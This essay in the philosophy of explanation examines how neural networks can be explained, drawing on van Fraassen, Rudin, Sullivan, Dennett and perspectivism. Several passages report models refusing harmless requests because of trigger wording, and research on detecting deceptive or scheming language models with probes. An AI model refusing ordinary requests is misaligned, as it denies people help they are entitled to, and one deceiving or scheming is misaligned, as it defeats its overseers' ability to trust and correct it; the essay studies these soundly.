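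One alternative is to count only a network's inputs and outputs as observable. This fits a bank's customers, who see only its decisions, but not its engineers, who can read every activation. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, goes further and claims that nobody can verify the values in a network's hidden layers, because training data rarely single out one setting of the weights. Exchanging hidden units, for instance, gives an equivalent network. But anyone who has the file that stores the weights can look them up, so his argument only shows that nobody could work them out from the data.

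If every activation counts as observable, constructive empiricism requires an acceptable explanation to predict both the final output and the activations it describes. This requirement is close to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi mean by explanatory faithfulness. A realist and a constructive empiricist would then run the same tests and reject the same explanations.

They could still disagree about experiments that nobody performs. The GPT-2 small experiment used three numbers between 1 and 10, which allows 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a computer could run a swap for every pair. But GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 word-pieces, so ordinary text allows roughly 10⁴⁷ sequences of only ten pieces, too many to test every swap. Van Fraassen asks a theory to fit everything observable that actually happens, whether or not anyone looks, but not what would have happened in experiments that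 never take place. Causal abstraction is a claim about all the swaps, so a constructive empiricist believes less than researchers usually assert. An engineer also wants more than the constructive empiricist believes, because engineers need to know what a model would do in situations that have not come up.

The other remaining disagreement is about content. Suppose all million swaps come out as predicted. If passing Harding's tests is enough to represent *x* + *y*, there is nothing left to be agnostic about. If representation requires something more, that further requirement is not unobservable in the way an electron is. Constructive empiricism therefore still gives a reason for caution about untried interventions and about meaning, but its original motive, the limit of human perception, no longer applies.

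### Explanations as answers to why-questions

*The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which has three parts. The topic, P, is the fact that someone asks about. The contrast class, X, is the set of alternatives that the person has in mind, including P. The relevance relation determines what sort of consideration counts as an answer. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A is true and bears the relevance relation to P and X.

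According to Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, van Fraassen wanted to solve two old problems, rejection and asymmetry. People sometimes rightly reject a request for an explanation. On his theory, this is because a why-question has presuppositions. The topic must be true, the other members of the contrast class must be false, and something must bear the relevance relation to the topic and contrast class. If any of these presuppositions fails, the question does not arise.

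The problem of asymmetry is that explanations seem to run in one direction. Given the position of the sun, a tower's height implies the length of its shadow and the shadow's length implies the height, but only the height seems to explain the shadow. Van Fraassen replies with a story about a nobleman's tower. The owner says he built it where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old that year. A servant says he wanted its shadow to reach, at every sunset, the terrace where he had first declared his love to a woman. If the servant is right, the shadow explains the height, because the question is now about the builder's aims.

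A refused loan shows how each part of the question affects the answer. Suppose a bank's network approves an application whenever the applicant's income exceeds existing debt by at least $25,000. Ana earns $40,000 and owes $20,000, so the network refuses her. It approves Ben, who earns the same but owes only $10,000, and Clara, who owes the same as Ana but earns $50,000. Suppose also that engineers have found an internal state that holds the gap between income and debt. The topic throughout is that the network refused Ana.

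| Contrast | Relevant: the application | Relevant: the network's internal state | Relevant: the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why Ana and not Ben? | She owes $10,000 more | The state held 20,000 for her and 30,000 for him | Past customers with her income but less debt repaid more often |
| Why Ana and not Clara? | She earns $10,000 less | The state held 20,000 for Ana and 30,000 for Clara | Past customers with her debt but more income repaid more often |

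If the relevant consideration is the application, changing the contrast from Ben to Clara changes the answer from debt to income. If it is the network's internal state, changing the contrast affects neither Ana's value nor the value it is compared with, because the network has already combined income and debt into one number. If Ana asks what she did to deserve the refusal, the proper response may be to reject the question, because the network's decision had nothing to do with what she deserved.

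All the answers in the table can be true together, because the context determines which question someone is asking and the facts determine whether the answer is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* point out that this relativity to context can disappear once someone states the hidden part of the question. For example, "Why Ana and not Ben, as far as their applications are concerned?" has the same answer whoever asks it. A realist can therefore accept van Fraassen's three parts, and defenders of the perspectival view have developed a similar idea. His position is anti-realist because he also claims that explaining is a use people make of science and that a theory's power to explain is no additional reason to believe it. On his view, even if Ana finds "you owe too much" entirely satisfying, her satisfaction is not evidence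 about the network.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that the theory puts no limits on the relevance relation, so almost anything could explain almost anything. If Ana believes in unlucky dates, "because you applied on the 13th" would seem to answer her question. A defender can reply that background knowledge rules this relation out, since the date has no influence on the decision. This reply is sensible, but it relies on a fact about the network rather than on Ana's interests.

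### Understanding without a true explanation

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also thinks van Fraassen's account lacks any sort of objectivity. His own pragmatism starts from a problem with factivity, the requirement in traditional theories that everything in an explanation be true. Páez argues that explanations of deep networks cannot meet this requirement, because no one can trace a particular success or failure to a causal path through the hidden layers. He proposes that researchers aim for understanding, which he thinks does not require complete truth.

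Páez borrows this idea from Catherine Elgin, who calls scientific idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". An underground map distorts the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels, which helps passengers understand the network, but it must still show the right lines, stations and interchanges. An engineer can likewise understand why a bridge collapsed by using Newton's physics, which is strictly false. Páez requires a surrogate model of a neural network to fit the original well enough, make clear where it is unreliable, and be comprehensible to its intended users. Doctors and parole officers will not acquire a computer scientist's expertise, so the best surrogate for one group may be useless to another.

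Páez does not, however, think usefulness alone is enough. He uses psychologists' distinction between functional and mechanistic understanding. An alarm clock's beeping can be explained functionally, by its owner having set it to wake her up, or mechanistically, by a circuit having closed between the buzzer and the power. In his view, many methods in explainable AI provide only functional understanding, because they relate inputs to decisions and ignore what happens in between. Someone who changes Ana's income and debt and watches the decision can form a rule of thumb from a few cases, but does not know why the rule holds or when it will fail.

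Páez gives several reasons why functional understanding falls short. A network may have learned patterns that hold in past data but not in future data, and its past success doesn't show whether it has. Explanations of this kind are also easy to adapt to what users want to hear. And if a decision harms someone, a court can't use past accuracy to assign responsibility. Páez writes that stopping at functional understanding means trusting the network like an oracle. He makes an exception for low-stakes uses, such as film recommendations, where finding the mechanism isn't worth the effort.

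This combination is somewhat unstable, because Páez relaxes the demand for truth on the grounds that the mechanism is out of reach, then criticises functional explanations for leaving the mechanism out. A surrogate can satisfy both demands only if it captures something of how the network works, and a simple model fitted to inputs and outputs may not. Páez also exaggerates how inaccessible the mechanism is. He mentions that networks are often random, but the randomness he describes comes from data selection, training and evaluation, and engineers can run a trained network repeatedly with the same weights. Researchers have since traced some causal paths through hidden layers, although only for limited behaviours. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez moves closer to Dewey and measures people's understanding of a system by how successfully they use it.

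### The charge of rationalisation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong" and that false explanations should not be used in decisions about people's health or freedom. If a surrogate model matched the original perfectly, a bank or court could use the surrogate and discard the original. A surrogate that does not match perfectly misdescribes the original for some inputs. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and someone who cannot tell which decisions it gets wrong has little reason to trust any of its explanations.

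Her more serious complaint is that a surrogate can predict well and still give the wrong reasons. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Race is correlated with both in the American data Rudin discusses, so a surrogate could reproduce many predictions with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black", even though the model doesn't use race. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary program used in American parole and bail decisions. ProPublica's journalists fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear and may depend on race only through its correlation with other factors.

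Rudin's remedy is to build models that people can read from the start. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 items of information. In a project on New York's electrical grid, she found that changing the algorithm altered performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results helped her team correct the data and substantially improve the predictions. These are good reasons to prefer simple models for tables of meaningful data, but they are weaker reasons for images and language, where large networks have a clear advantage.

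In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) restates the worry as what he calls the rationalisation objection. His main example is LIME, the best-known method for fitting a linear surrogate around a single decision.

1. The surrogate computes a different function from the network.
2. The surrogate is imperfectly faithful, meaning that it sometimes predicts a different decision.
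3. If both are true of an explanation, it probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Surrogates therefore do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher grants the first two premises and denies the third, because it would discredit much of science. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature on the assumption that its molecules do not interact. They do interact, and the law becomes inaccurate in some conditions, but students who learn it understand gases better. His other example, from Potochnik, is a model that is further from the truth. Vampire bats feed regurgitated blood to others that failed to find a meal. Biologists explain how this sharing could evolve by modeling it as a game in which two bats meet repeatedly, in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. No real bat population is like this, but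 the model shows how sharing can benefit a bat in the long run.

He then looks for features that distinguish such idealisations from plain mistakes, and finds three in LIME. It simplifies by replacing a network with a short linear formula. It flags what makes no difference, for example by greying out the parts of a photograph that had little influence on the label. And it isolates one causal pattern by leaving others out. LIME covers only small changes to Ana's application, so it may give no weight to a factor that would matter if it changed greatly. Fleisher thinks this suits applicants, who can usually make only small changes. LIME can also expose a bad classifier. As a test, its inventors deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not, and LIME showed that the classifier was relying on the snow.

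The reply defeats the general principle in premise 3, but it does less to show that any particular surrogate provides understanding. Fleisher partly concedes this when he calls the three features fallible evidence and requires a model to predict well on other grounds. Flagging and isolating are also in tension. When a surrogate gives a factor no weight, the factor may make no difference, or it may make a difference that the method has set aside. A physicist who omits molecular interactions knows which of these applies and at what pressures the answer changes, but Ana has only a bar chart and cannot tell which applies.

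Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends surrogates on narrower grounds, considering only scientific uses, in which a network has learned to predict something in nature and researchers want to understand nature, not the network. A surrogate may then suggest a hypothesis about a disease, which a laboratory can test. If the experiment succeeds, it matters little whether the surrogate described the network correctly. This is a strong case for surrogates as a source of ideas, but it does not help Ana, who needs an explanation of the network's decision itself.

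### A test for deceptive explanations

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is no objection, but asks how to recognise an idealisation that has failed. For example, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed, to save computation, that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute responsible for the model later removed the assumption. The ideal gas law is also false, but in the conditions where physicists use it, it distorts only factors that don't affect the result.

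Sullivan's test has four stages, and an explanation must pass each of them and keep them consistent with one another.

1. **Purpose.** Researchers state what the explanation is for and whether that is appropriate in the situation.
2. **Idealisation practice.** They identify and justify a way of simplifying. Sullivan assumes that explainable AI aims at minimalist idealisation, which keeps the factors that make a difference and distorts only the rest.
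3. **Ideals and rules.** They turn the practice's aims into a test that the method can pass or fail.
4. **User-facing explanation.** They check that the people who receive the explanation understand what it is for and where it is limited.

For the third stage, she suggests three rules. The *map* rule requires that *e*(*x*) = *b*(*x*) for every input *x*, where *e* is the surrogate and *b* is the network. The *elimination* rule requires that the network's decision stay the same when any of the features the surrogate marks as irrelevant are removed. The *prob* rule requires only that one of the other rules hold with a probability above some threshold.

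*Elimination* captures Rudin's complaint about race. The surrogate that uses only race might nearly pass *map*, but it fails *elimination* because it treats age and criminal history as irrelevant, and removing them from the original model would change its predictions. The rule needs more detail before anyone can apply it. A network normally requires a value for every input, so "removing" Ana's income means replacing it with another value, such as zero or the average income, and the decision may depend on which value is used.

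The leading methods do badly by these rules. In a 2019 comparison, the most faithful method only approached 85% agreement with the original model, and LIME often scored lower. Other researchers hid the most important feature from both LIME and SHAP, a method that uses game theory to divide credit for a decision among the inputs. Sullivan concludes that these methods probably distort factors that make a difference. She knew of no experiment that tested *elimination* directly, though researchers had already scored heat maps by deleting pixels and measuring the effect on a network's output.

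Her analysis of purposes is especially useful for loans. Ana may want to know why the network refused her, or what she could do to get a loan next time. Páez notes that these are different requests, because the answer to a why-question states a fact, while "if you paid off $5,000, the network would approve you" states what would happen if things were different. Sullivan adds that the two requests need different idealisations. An explanation of the refusal has to match the network, and advice also has to match the world outside it. For example, the network would approve Ana if she earned $5,000 more, but if she had to borrow $5,000 for a car to get to a better-paid job, the gap between her income and debt would stay at $20,000.

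Advice can also conceal discrimination. If the network refused someone mainly because of her sex, her sex will not appear on a list of things she could change. Sullivan allows such advice to leave out the main reason for a decision, provided that whoever gives it makes clear that it does not explain the decision. This condition is essential, but a bank could easily neglect it.

She also suggests that auditors could guard against the failure of any one method by using LIME, SHAP and other methods together, since a trick that fools one may not fool the rest. Chemists similarly use two models of molecular bonds that make incompatible assumptions, because each is good at something different. But someone would have to decide how to weigh the explanation methods when they disagree, and ordinary users might find several conflicting explanations more confusing than one.

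### Whose purpose counts

Sullivan's test puts purpose first, but *map* and *elimination* compare the explanation with the network. A strict instrumentalist would measure usefulness directly instead. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) does this by using decision theory to calculate how much an explanation could improve a person's decisions. The paper reanalyses two experiments in which people made judgements with the help of an AI system. When the task was to spot deceptive hotel reviews, explanations contained information that people lacked, and all three kinds improved their decisions. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, most of the explanations added little to what people had already worked out from the text. The framework would have predicted that explanations would not help with this task.

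In both tasks, the right answer was a fact about the text, so a heat map that misdescribed the network could still score well if it happened to highlight suspicious phrases. If the decision were whether to deploy the network, the relevant facts would be about the network itself, and a false explanation could lead to a harmful choice. An instrumentalist can thus explain why accuracy matters in some cases without making it the standard for all of them.

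Choosing the purpose of an explanation is harder. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of tools for identifying fake reviews, describes a dilemma between explanations that are faithful to the model but unusable and explanations that people find helpful but that have little connection to what the model did. Helpful but unfaithful explanations can do harm even when their designers follow good practice. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that research into which explanations suit people best also supplies the means to deceive them, and they demonstrate the problem in a user study. In *When Explanations Deceive* (2026), Tekkesinoglu attributes deceptive explanations to technical limitations, cognitive biases and organisations' priorities as well as malice.

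"Why Should I Trust You?" presents LIME as a way to establish trust. If trust is the purpose, an explanation that persuades Ana to accept an unfair refusal succeeds. An instrumentalist who wants to call it a bad explanation must say that Ana's purposes matter more than the bank's, or that the bank should want only trust that the network deserves. The decision-theoretic measure cannot settle this, because someone must choose whose decisions to score, and by what payoff, before calculating it.

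## Dennett's stances and real patterns

Like the instrumentalists, Daniel Dennett cared about what people gain from an explanation, but he also asked what must be true of a system for anyone to benefit from predicting it. He answered that its behaviour must contain a pattern, which exists whether or not anyone uses it.

### Three ways to explain a refusal

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguished three strategies of prediction, which he called stances. From the physical stance, one works out what a thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes the thing will work as designed. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring, for example, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to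 have in its situation, and predicts that it will act on them.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to open a neighbour's front door without the key, and the language model behind it declines.

| Stance | Why the model declined | What the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Voltages in the chips changed in a certain order and produced the signals for the words of the refusal | The exact reply to this exact message, and the effects of an overheating chip |
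| Design | Training made refusals likely for messages like this one | Refusal of other messages that resemble the ones in safety training |
| Intentional | It believes the user wants to break in, and it wants to avoid helping burglars | Refusal of the same request in other words, and help for someone locked out of their own home |

In practice, nobody uses the physical stance on a chatbot. The forum post *Making the “stance” explicit* widens the stance to include explanations based on which neurons fired. But on Dennett's definition, a description of activations is more abstract than a physical one, because the same calculation can run on different chips. An explanation that assigns functions to the parts of a circuit takes the design stance.

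The design of a trained network is also ambiguous. Developers intend the model to refuse harmful requests, but training may have taught it something else. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) studies the wording left in harmful training examples after the explicitly harmful words are removed. In a model's hidden states, the harmless requests it rejected were closer to this wording than the harmless requests it accepted. A model might therefore refuse to help someone locked out of their own home because the question is worded like a burglar's. An account of what training produced would predict this refusal, whereas the intentional stance and the developers' intended design would both predict that the model helps.

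Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that models vary widely in whether they reason carefully about refusals or have only learned a trigger. To show how to tell these cases apart, they use the example of a dog that whines by the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and has no plan to change the owner's mind. A similar test on the chatbot would change the user's apparent purpose and the wording one at a time.

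The intentional stance would be worthless if it worked equally well on everything. Dennett imagined a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We can use this belief and desire to predict correctly that the lectern will not move, but we could predict that just as well without them. The same would be true of a chatbot that answered every message with an identical refusal.

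### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made the idea of predictive gain more exact. A computer program printed ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars. It printed this "bar code" in six frames, with different amounts of random noise. To decide which frames really contain the pattern, Dennett used Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which data are random if no description of them is shorter than a list of the data. Dennett called this list the bit map, and for each frame it takes 900 bits, one per dot. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

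How much shorter the description can be depends on the noise. If each dot has a probability *p* of having flipped to the wrong colour, a description can state the pattern and then identify the exceptions. Identifying them with an efficient code takes about 900·*H*(*p*) bits, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the binary entropy, a measure of the uncertainty about each dot. The figures below are calculated from this formula and are not Dennett's.

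| Noise | Expected exceptions | Bits to identify them | Saving, before the cost of stating the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

Dennett's example of a description lists the exceptions to the pattern one by one ("dots 57, 88, …"). Identifying one dot among 900 takes nearly ten bits, so at 10% noise the list takes about 880 bits, almost as many as the 900-bit bit map, and at 25% it is much longer than the bit map. Two of Dennett's frames have 25% noise, and the bar code is real in them only because a shorter code than this list exists.

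The number of bits needed to state the pattern also matters. If the pattern takes 50 bits to state, using it to describe a 900-dot frame saves nothing once the noise passes about 36%. For a frame ten times as large, it would still save about 200 bits at 40% noise. Whether a faint pattern counts as real therefore depends on how much data the description covers.

Dennett also required that a description belong to a general system. One could call a frame "F" and transmit only that letter, but a system with a name for every possible frame would need names 900 bits long. Similarly, a few entries from an SAE's dictionary describe an activation briefly only if the receiver already has the dictionary, so a fair comparison has to include the dictionary's length, spread over all the activations it helps to describe.

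This criterion is easy to meet, so a real pattern may still make a poor explanation. If a chatbot refused slightly more of the messages written in capital letters, a long enough record of its refusals would contain a real pattern, but the pattern would explain hardly any of them. Someone also has to choose which data to describe before asking whether a pattern is real. Even a file of weights meets the criterion if the data are the network's outputs for every possible input, since that list would be vastly longer than the file, but the file provides no compression if the data are the weights themselves.

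Dennett used John Conway's Game of Life to show that patterns matter even when nothing is hidden. Life takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and every other cell goes off. This rule is enough to work out every later state of the grid. But one five-cell shape, the glider, reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four ticks, so anyone who knows this can predict that it will be 100 cells further along after 400 ticks, without applying the rule. The prediction fails if something else on the grid gets in the glider's way. Researchers who can read every weight of a network are in a similar position, because they still have to find the patterns that would let them predict its behaviour without computing every step.

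### Different winning bets on the same data

Two people can find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on the next dot by assuming the dots follow the bar code pattern, and accepts that noise will make him lose some bets. Brown has found some order in the noise and uses a more complicated rule that is wrong only 5% of the time. If Jones is wrong 25% of the time and both bet a dollar at even odds, Jones gains 50 cents a bet on average and Brown gains 90. But Jones earns more if he can place two bets in the time Brown needs to work out one. Brown may call Jones's pattern a mere appearance, but Jones replies that he would be broke if it were an illusion.

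A realist need not worry about this case, because Brown's rule gives the shorter description once there is enough data, and Jones has a rough version of the same truth. In Dennett's harder case, Brown and Jones attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her well, and each treats his own failures as noise. Their predictions sometimes conflict on important matters, even on whether she will kill herself, and neither is consistently right when they disagree. Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact about which of them describes Ella's real beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett rejected the comparison because his rival interpreters can make different predictions.

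Evidence from Ella's brain just before she acts would favour one interpreter. Dennett replied that anyone who uses such evidence has left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. Gathering it is seldom practical with people, but researchers can rerun a network and change its activations. Suppose one observer says the chatbot refuses in order to protect the neighbour, and another says it does so to protect its developer's reputation. Both may predict most of its refusals. Experiments on its activations might show which observer is right about the next refusal, though they would not necessarily settle which desire to attribute to the chatbot.

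Attributing desires to language models is especially difficult. Smith and colleagues point out that observers of an animal can usually assume it wants things like food and safety, and can then infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are in doubt. Changing the prompt to test a belief may also change the belief, or lead the model to play a role.

Dennett's example of the two bettors shows why his position falls between the instrumental and perspectival views. Like an instrumentalist, he let costs and payoffs determine which pattern a person should use. But he also held a view close to perspectivism, that both patterns are in the data and an observer needs the right standpoint to find them.

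### Two readings of mild realism

Dennett called his position mild realism. By contrast, Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain, a view Dennett called "industrial-strength Realism." Readers have understood mild realism in two ways.

On the realist reading, patterns are part of the world. Dennett wrote that people are free to adopt the intentional stance, but that its success or failure is an objective fact. He also thought that patterns have causal power. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws more people into a restaurant in New York than in Tokyo because more passers-by understand it, and changing what they understand affects the crowd more than changing the sign's colour. On this reading, "the model declined because it took the user for a burglar" can be true even if no single component encodes that thought.

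The instrumentalist reading relies on other passages, in which Dennett wrote that all there is to having a belief is being a system that people can reliably predict by attributing the belief to it, and that an observer chooses between rival patterns on pragmatic grounds. He also compared beliefs to centres of gravity. The comparison drew criticism from Peter Smith, who regarded centres of gravity as useful simplifications that are strictly false, and from Fred Dretske, who regarded them as real. Dennett answered that the centre of all the socks he had ever lost is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but only the centre of gravity helps describe real forces. This answer ties being real to being useful, so it doesn't settle which reading is right.

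*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary written for AI safety researchers, concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, only a fact about how well the intentional stance works for a given observer. In 1981, however, Dennett said he wanted to discourage the view that something could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) leans towards realism, treating the usefulness of describing AI systems as agents as good evidence that they really are agents, though it mentions models' inconsistent answers as evidence against this. Dennett thought that having beliefs required only the right kind of predictability, so he did not treat usefulness as evidence of a further fact about agency.

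Dennett's texts support the realist reading on whether a pattern exists, and the instrumentalist reading on which of two patterns to use. He ended the 1991 paper by leaving the choice between the two labels to anyone who still found them helpful.

Dennett was clearer that his view does not imply that a pattern in behaviour has a matching pattern inside the system that produces it. This matters for probes trained to detect deception, because a model might deceive people in ways that are easy to describe from the intentional stance, yet produce each deception by a different mechanism. Smith and colleagues consider it an open empirical question whether deceptive behaviours share an internal mechanism that a probe could find.

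### Belief-desire explanations of machine decisions

Judges and councils usually explain their decisions by citing what they believed and wanted. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that this kind of explanation is often enough for judging whether a machine's decision was justified. The explanation must be brief enough to understand and reliably predict the system's decisions, but it need not be complete or faithful to the network's computation.

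Zerilli argues partly from parity, holding that when a machine takes over a person's job, the same standards should apply unless there is a reason to change them. When a council bans tall buildings, residents learn more from hearing that it wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities than from scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli also thinks brevity and prediction matter in themselves. Prediction alone is not enough, because someone could simulate a system perfectly and still not understand why it acts as it does. But a brief explanation also needs predictions to check that the factors it cites were really at work.

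One of Zerilli's examples is a network that uses 80 facts about a prisoner to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its "beliefs" are these facts and the generalisations it has learned, such as "offenders over 21 whose offence rates above 8 out of 10 are high-risk". Its "desire" is to assign a risk score, which Zerilli admits is rather trivial. If the network associated Hispanic heritage with crime, knowing this would be enough to challenge a Hispanic prisoner's score. The explanation lets people judge the decision but does not show that it was good. Zerilli takes no position on whether such beliefs correspond to anything inside the network, so a supporter of any of the three views could accept his argument.

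Zerilli's treatment of Rudin's complaint about race is less convincing. He says that if a model uses age and criminal history but not race, an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores. A prisoner given this explanation would wrongly expect someone of another race with the same age and record to get a different score. Zerilli himself cites a legal standard under which an explanation should let people tell how much a particular input influenced the output. If reliable prediction includes predicting what happens when an input changes, the explanation citing race fails his test. To pass, an explanation must be faithful to how the decision depends on the inputs, but it need not be faithful to what every layer does.

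Zerilli accepts that some purposes, such as repairing a malfunction, require deeper explanations, as do some puzzling correlations. For example, a medical system may find that patients with asthma recover better from pneumonia, which makes sense only to someone who knows that doctors treat them more aggressively.

He also assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives. That is reasonable for a network that outputs a risk score, but harder to assume about language models. Smith and colleagues see early signs of an ability to scheme in these models, although they doubt that the existing test cases clearly show strategic deception. A chatbot's stated reason for a refusal therefore needs checking against its behaviour in other situations.

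### An observer who could compute everything

Robert Nozick objected to the intentional stance by imagining Martians who could calculate the movement of every particle on Earth. They could predict the stock market without attributing a belief to anyone, so beliefs might seem to exist only for observers with limited minds.

Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. They could predict a stockbroker's exact finger movements as he ordered 500 shares in General Motors. But the market would have reacted the same way if he had placed the order with any of countless other movements, or if another broker had placed it. Dennett also imagined a prediction contest in which a Martian and an Earthling hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. She repeats that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and tells the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. Both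 contestants predict that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian has to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way, and the Earthling's success would look like magic to it.

Dennett added that the Martians could not avoid intentional concepts entirely, because anyone who makes a bet with others, or tries to learn what they know, treats them as having beliefs. This argument is persuasive for Martians who communicate, but one who calculated in isolation could make its predictions from physics alone.

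The stockbroker example is the stronger reply. An observer who computed every activation in the chatbot would know that this message leads to a refusal, and could also compute the replies to the same request in French, in slang or with spelling mistakes. The resulting list would not include what the messages have in common. An observer with unlimited memory might never need to state it, so Nozick was right that the need for patterns depends on the observer, but their existence does not. The bar code at 25% noise can be described in fewer than 900 bits, even if a Martian can easily store all 900. A strict instrumentalist would have to say that the Martian loses nothing by ignoring the shorter description, whereas Dennett would say that the Martian does not know something about the frame.

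## The perspectival view that explanations are correct relative to a question or level

Perspectivists hold that every scientific account describes the world from some standpoint but can still be correct. Similarly, Dennett's two bettors found different patterns in the same dots, and both patterns were real. Applied to GPT-2 small, the view implies that "it adds the first two numbers first" may be a correct explanation, but only as an answer to a particular question at a particular level of description. Perspectivism is hard to distinguish from realism, since realists also accept that people ask different questions.

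### Giere's comparison with vision

Ronald Giere brought perspectivism into recent philosophy of science with his 2006 book *Scientific Perspectivism*, which starts from colour vision. Most people have three kinds of colour-sensitive cell in the eye and dogs have two, so a person and a dog see the same ball in different colours. Neither colour is uniquely correct, though the ball they see is real. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science*, Giere thought that scientific instruments are selective in the same way. A CAT scan uses X-rays to show the brain's structure, while a PET scan uses gamma rays to show its activity.

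Giere extended the argument to theories, which he regarded as sets of models. A scientist builds a model to represent chosen features of a target for a purpose, and the model only has to be similar enough to the target in those respects. Because no model fits its target perfectly, Giere thought scientists could claim similarity but not truth. If they do speak of truth, he wrote, "truth claims are always relative to a perspective". He still held, with realists, that a world exists independently of our minds and that models represent it, but he gave up the claim that the best theories are true without qualification.

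Maps are often used to illustrate perspectivism, but they can also support an objection to it. Chakravartty (2010) notes in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation* that the Mercator projection shows the shapes of land masses well and their relative sizes badly, while the Peters projection does the reverse. But anyone who says that Greenland looks too big on a Mercator map is comparing the map with Greenland's actual area, which doesn't depend on any projection.

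Perspectival facts are propositions that are true only relative to some perspective. Chakravartty argues that perspectivism is controversial only if it adds either that people cannot know any other kind of fact or that no other kind exists. Instruments detect only some features of the world, but this supports neither claim, because people can still use them to establish facts that do not depend on a perspective. For example, an experiment that detects only electric charge and motion can establish that charged bodies exert forces on each other.

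The claim that people can't know facts independent of a perspective is especially hard to defend for neural networks. Giere argued that a model could fit the world exactly only if it were complete. A copy of a network's weights is complete in the relevant sense, since it reproduces every activation on every input. Facts about a network that don't depend on a perspective are therefore easy to obtain. A perspectivist about networks has to limit the view to explanations, which select from these facts.

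### What Massimi keeps of realism

Michela Massimi's perspectivism keeps more of realism. She holds that scientists' methods for deciding whether a claim is true depend on their perspective, but whether it is true does not. For example, Newton and today's particle physicists both value precision, but they would count different measurements as precise. Scientists must also be able to assess a claim from perspectives other than the one in which it arose, so a claim is not true merely because it meets its own community's standards. Massimi and McCoy, who edited the 2020 collection *Understanding Perspectivism*, use truth to distinguish perspectivism from pragmatism. The classical pragmatists redefined truth in terms of inquiry or successful practice, whereas perspectivists typically still hold that a true claim corresponds to the way things are.

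Massimi (2022) develops this position in *Perspectival Realism*. She defines a perspective broadly, as the practices of a scientific community at a given time, including its claims to knowledge, its instruments and theories, and its principles for justifying those claims. In a review of the book, Potochnik explains its comparison with painting. A painter works from one vantage point, but the lines of the picture converge on a vanishing point. Scientists likewise start from their own community's position but aim at conclusions that other communities can also reach. The position is realist because it holds that some events are stable in a lawlike way whether or not anyone studies them. Such an event becomes a phenomenon for science when communities with different data and methods can all infer its stability.

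Potochnik doubts that communities converge as often as this requires. Researchers in genetics and neuroscience define human aggression differently, and they may go on doing so because each definition suits its own field's aims. Similarly, interpretability researchers who train probes and those who train SAEs may keep using "feature" to mean different things, without negotiating a shared meaning or being worse off for it.

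### Questions, levels and observers

Calling an explanation correct "relative to a perspective" can mean that its correctness depends on a question, on a level of description or on an observer. These three claims depart from realism to different degrees.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, lists several questions that a refused loan applicant like Ana might ask. One is which applications close to hers the network would have approved. She earns $40,000 and owes $20,000, and the network requires income to exceed debt by $25,000. If she measures closeness as straight-line distance in dollars, the closest approved application has $2,500 more income and $2,500 less debt. If she adds up the percentage changes in the two figures, the closest one has $5,000 more income and the same debt, because $5,000 is 12.5% of her income but 25% of her debt. She might also ask why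 the bank used this network and not a simpler model, a question she would leave out if she only compared herself with other applicants.

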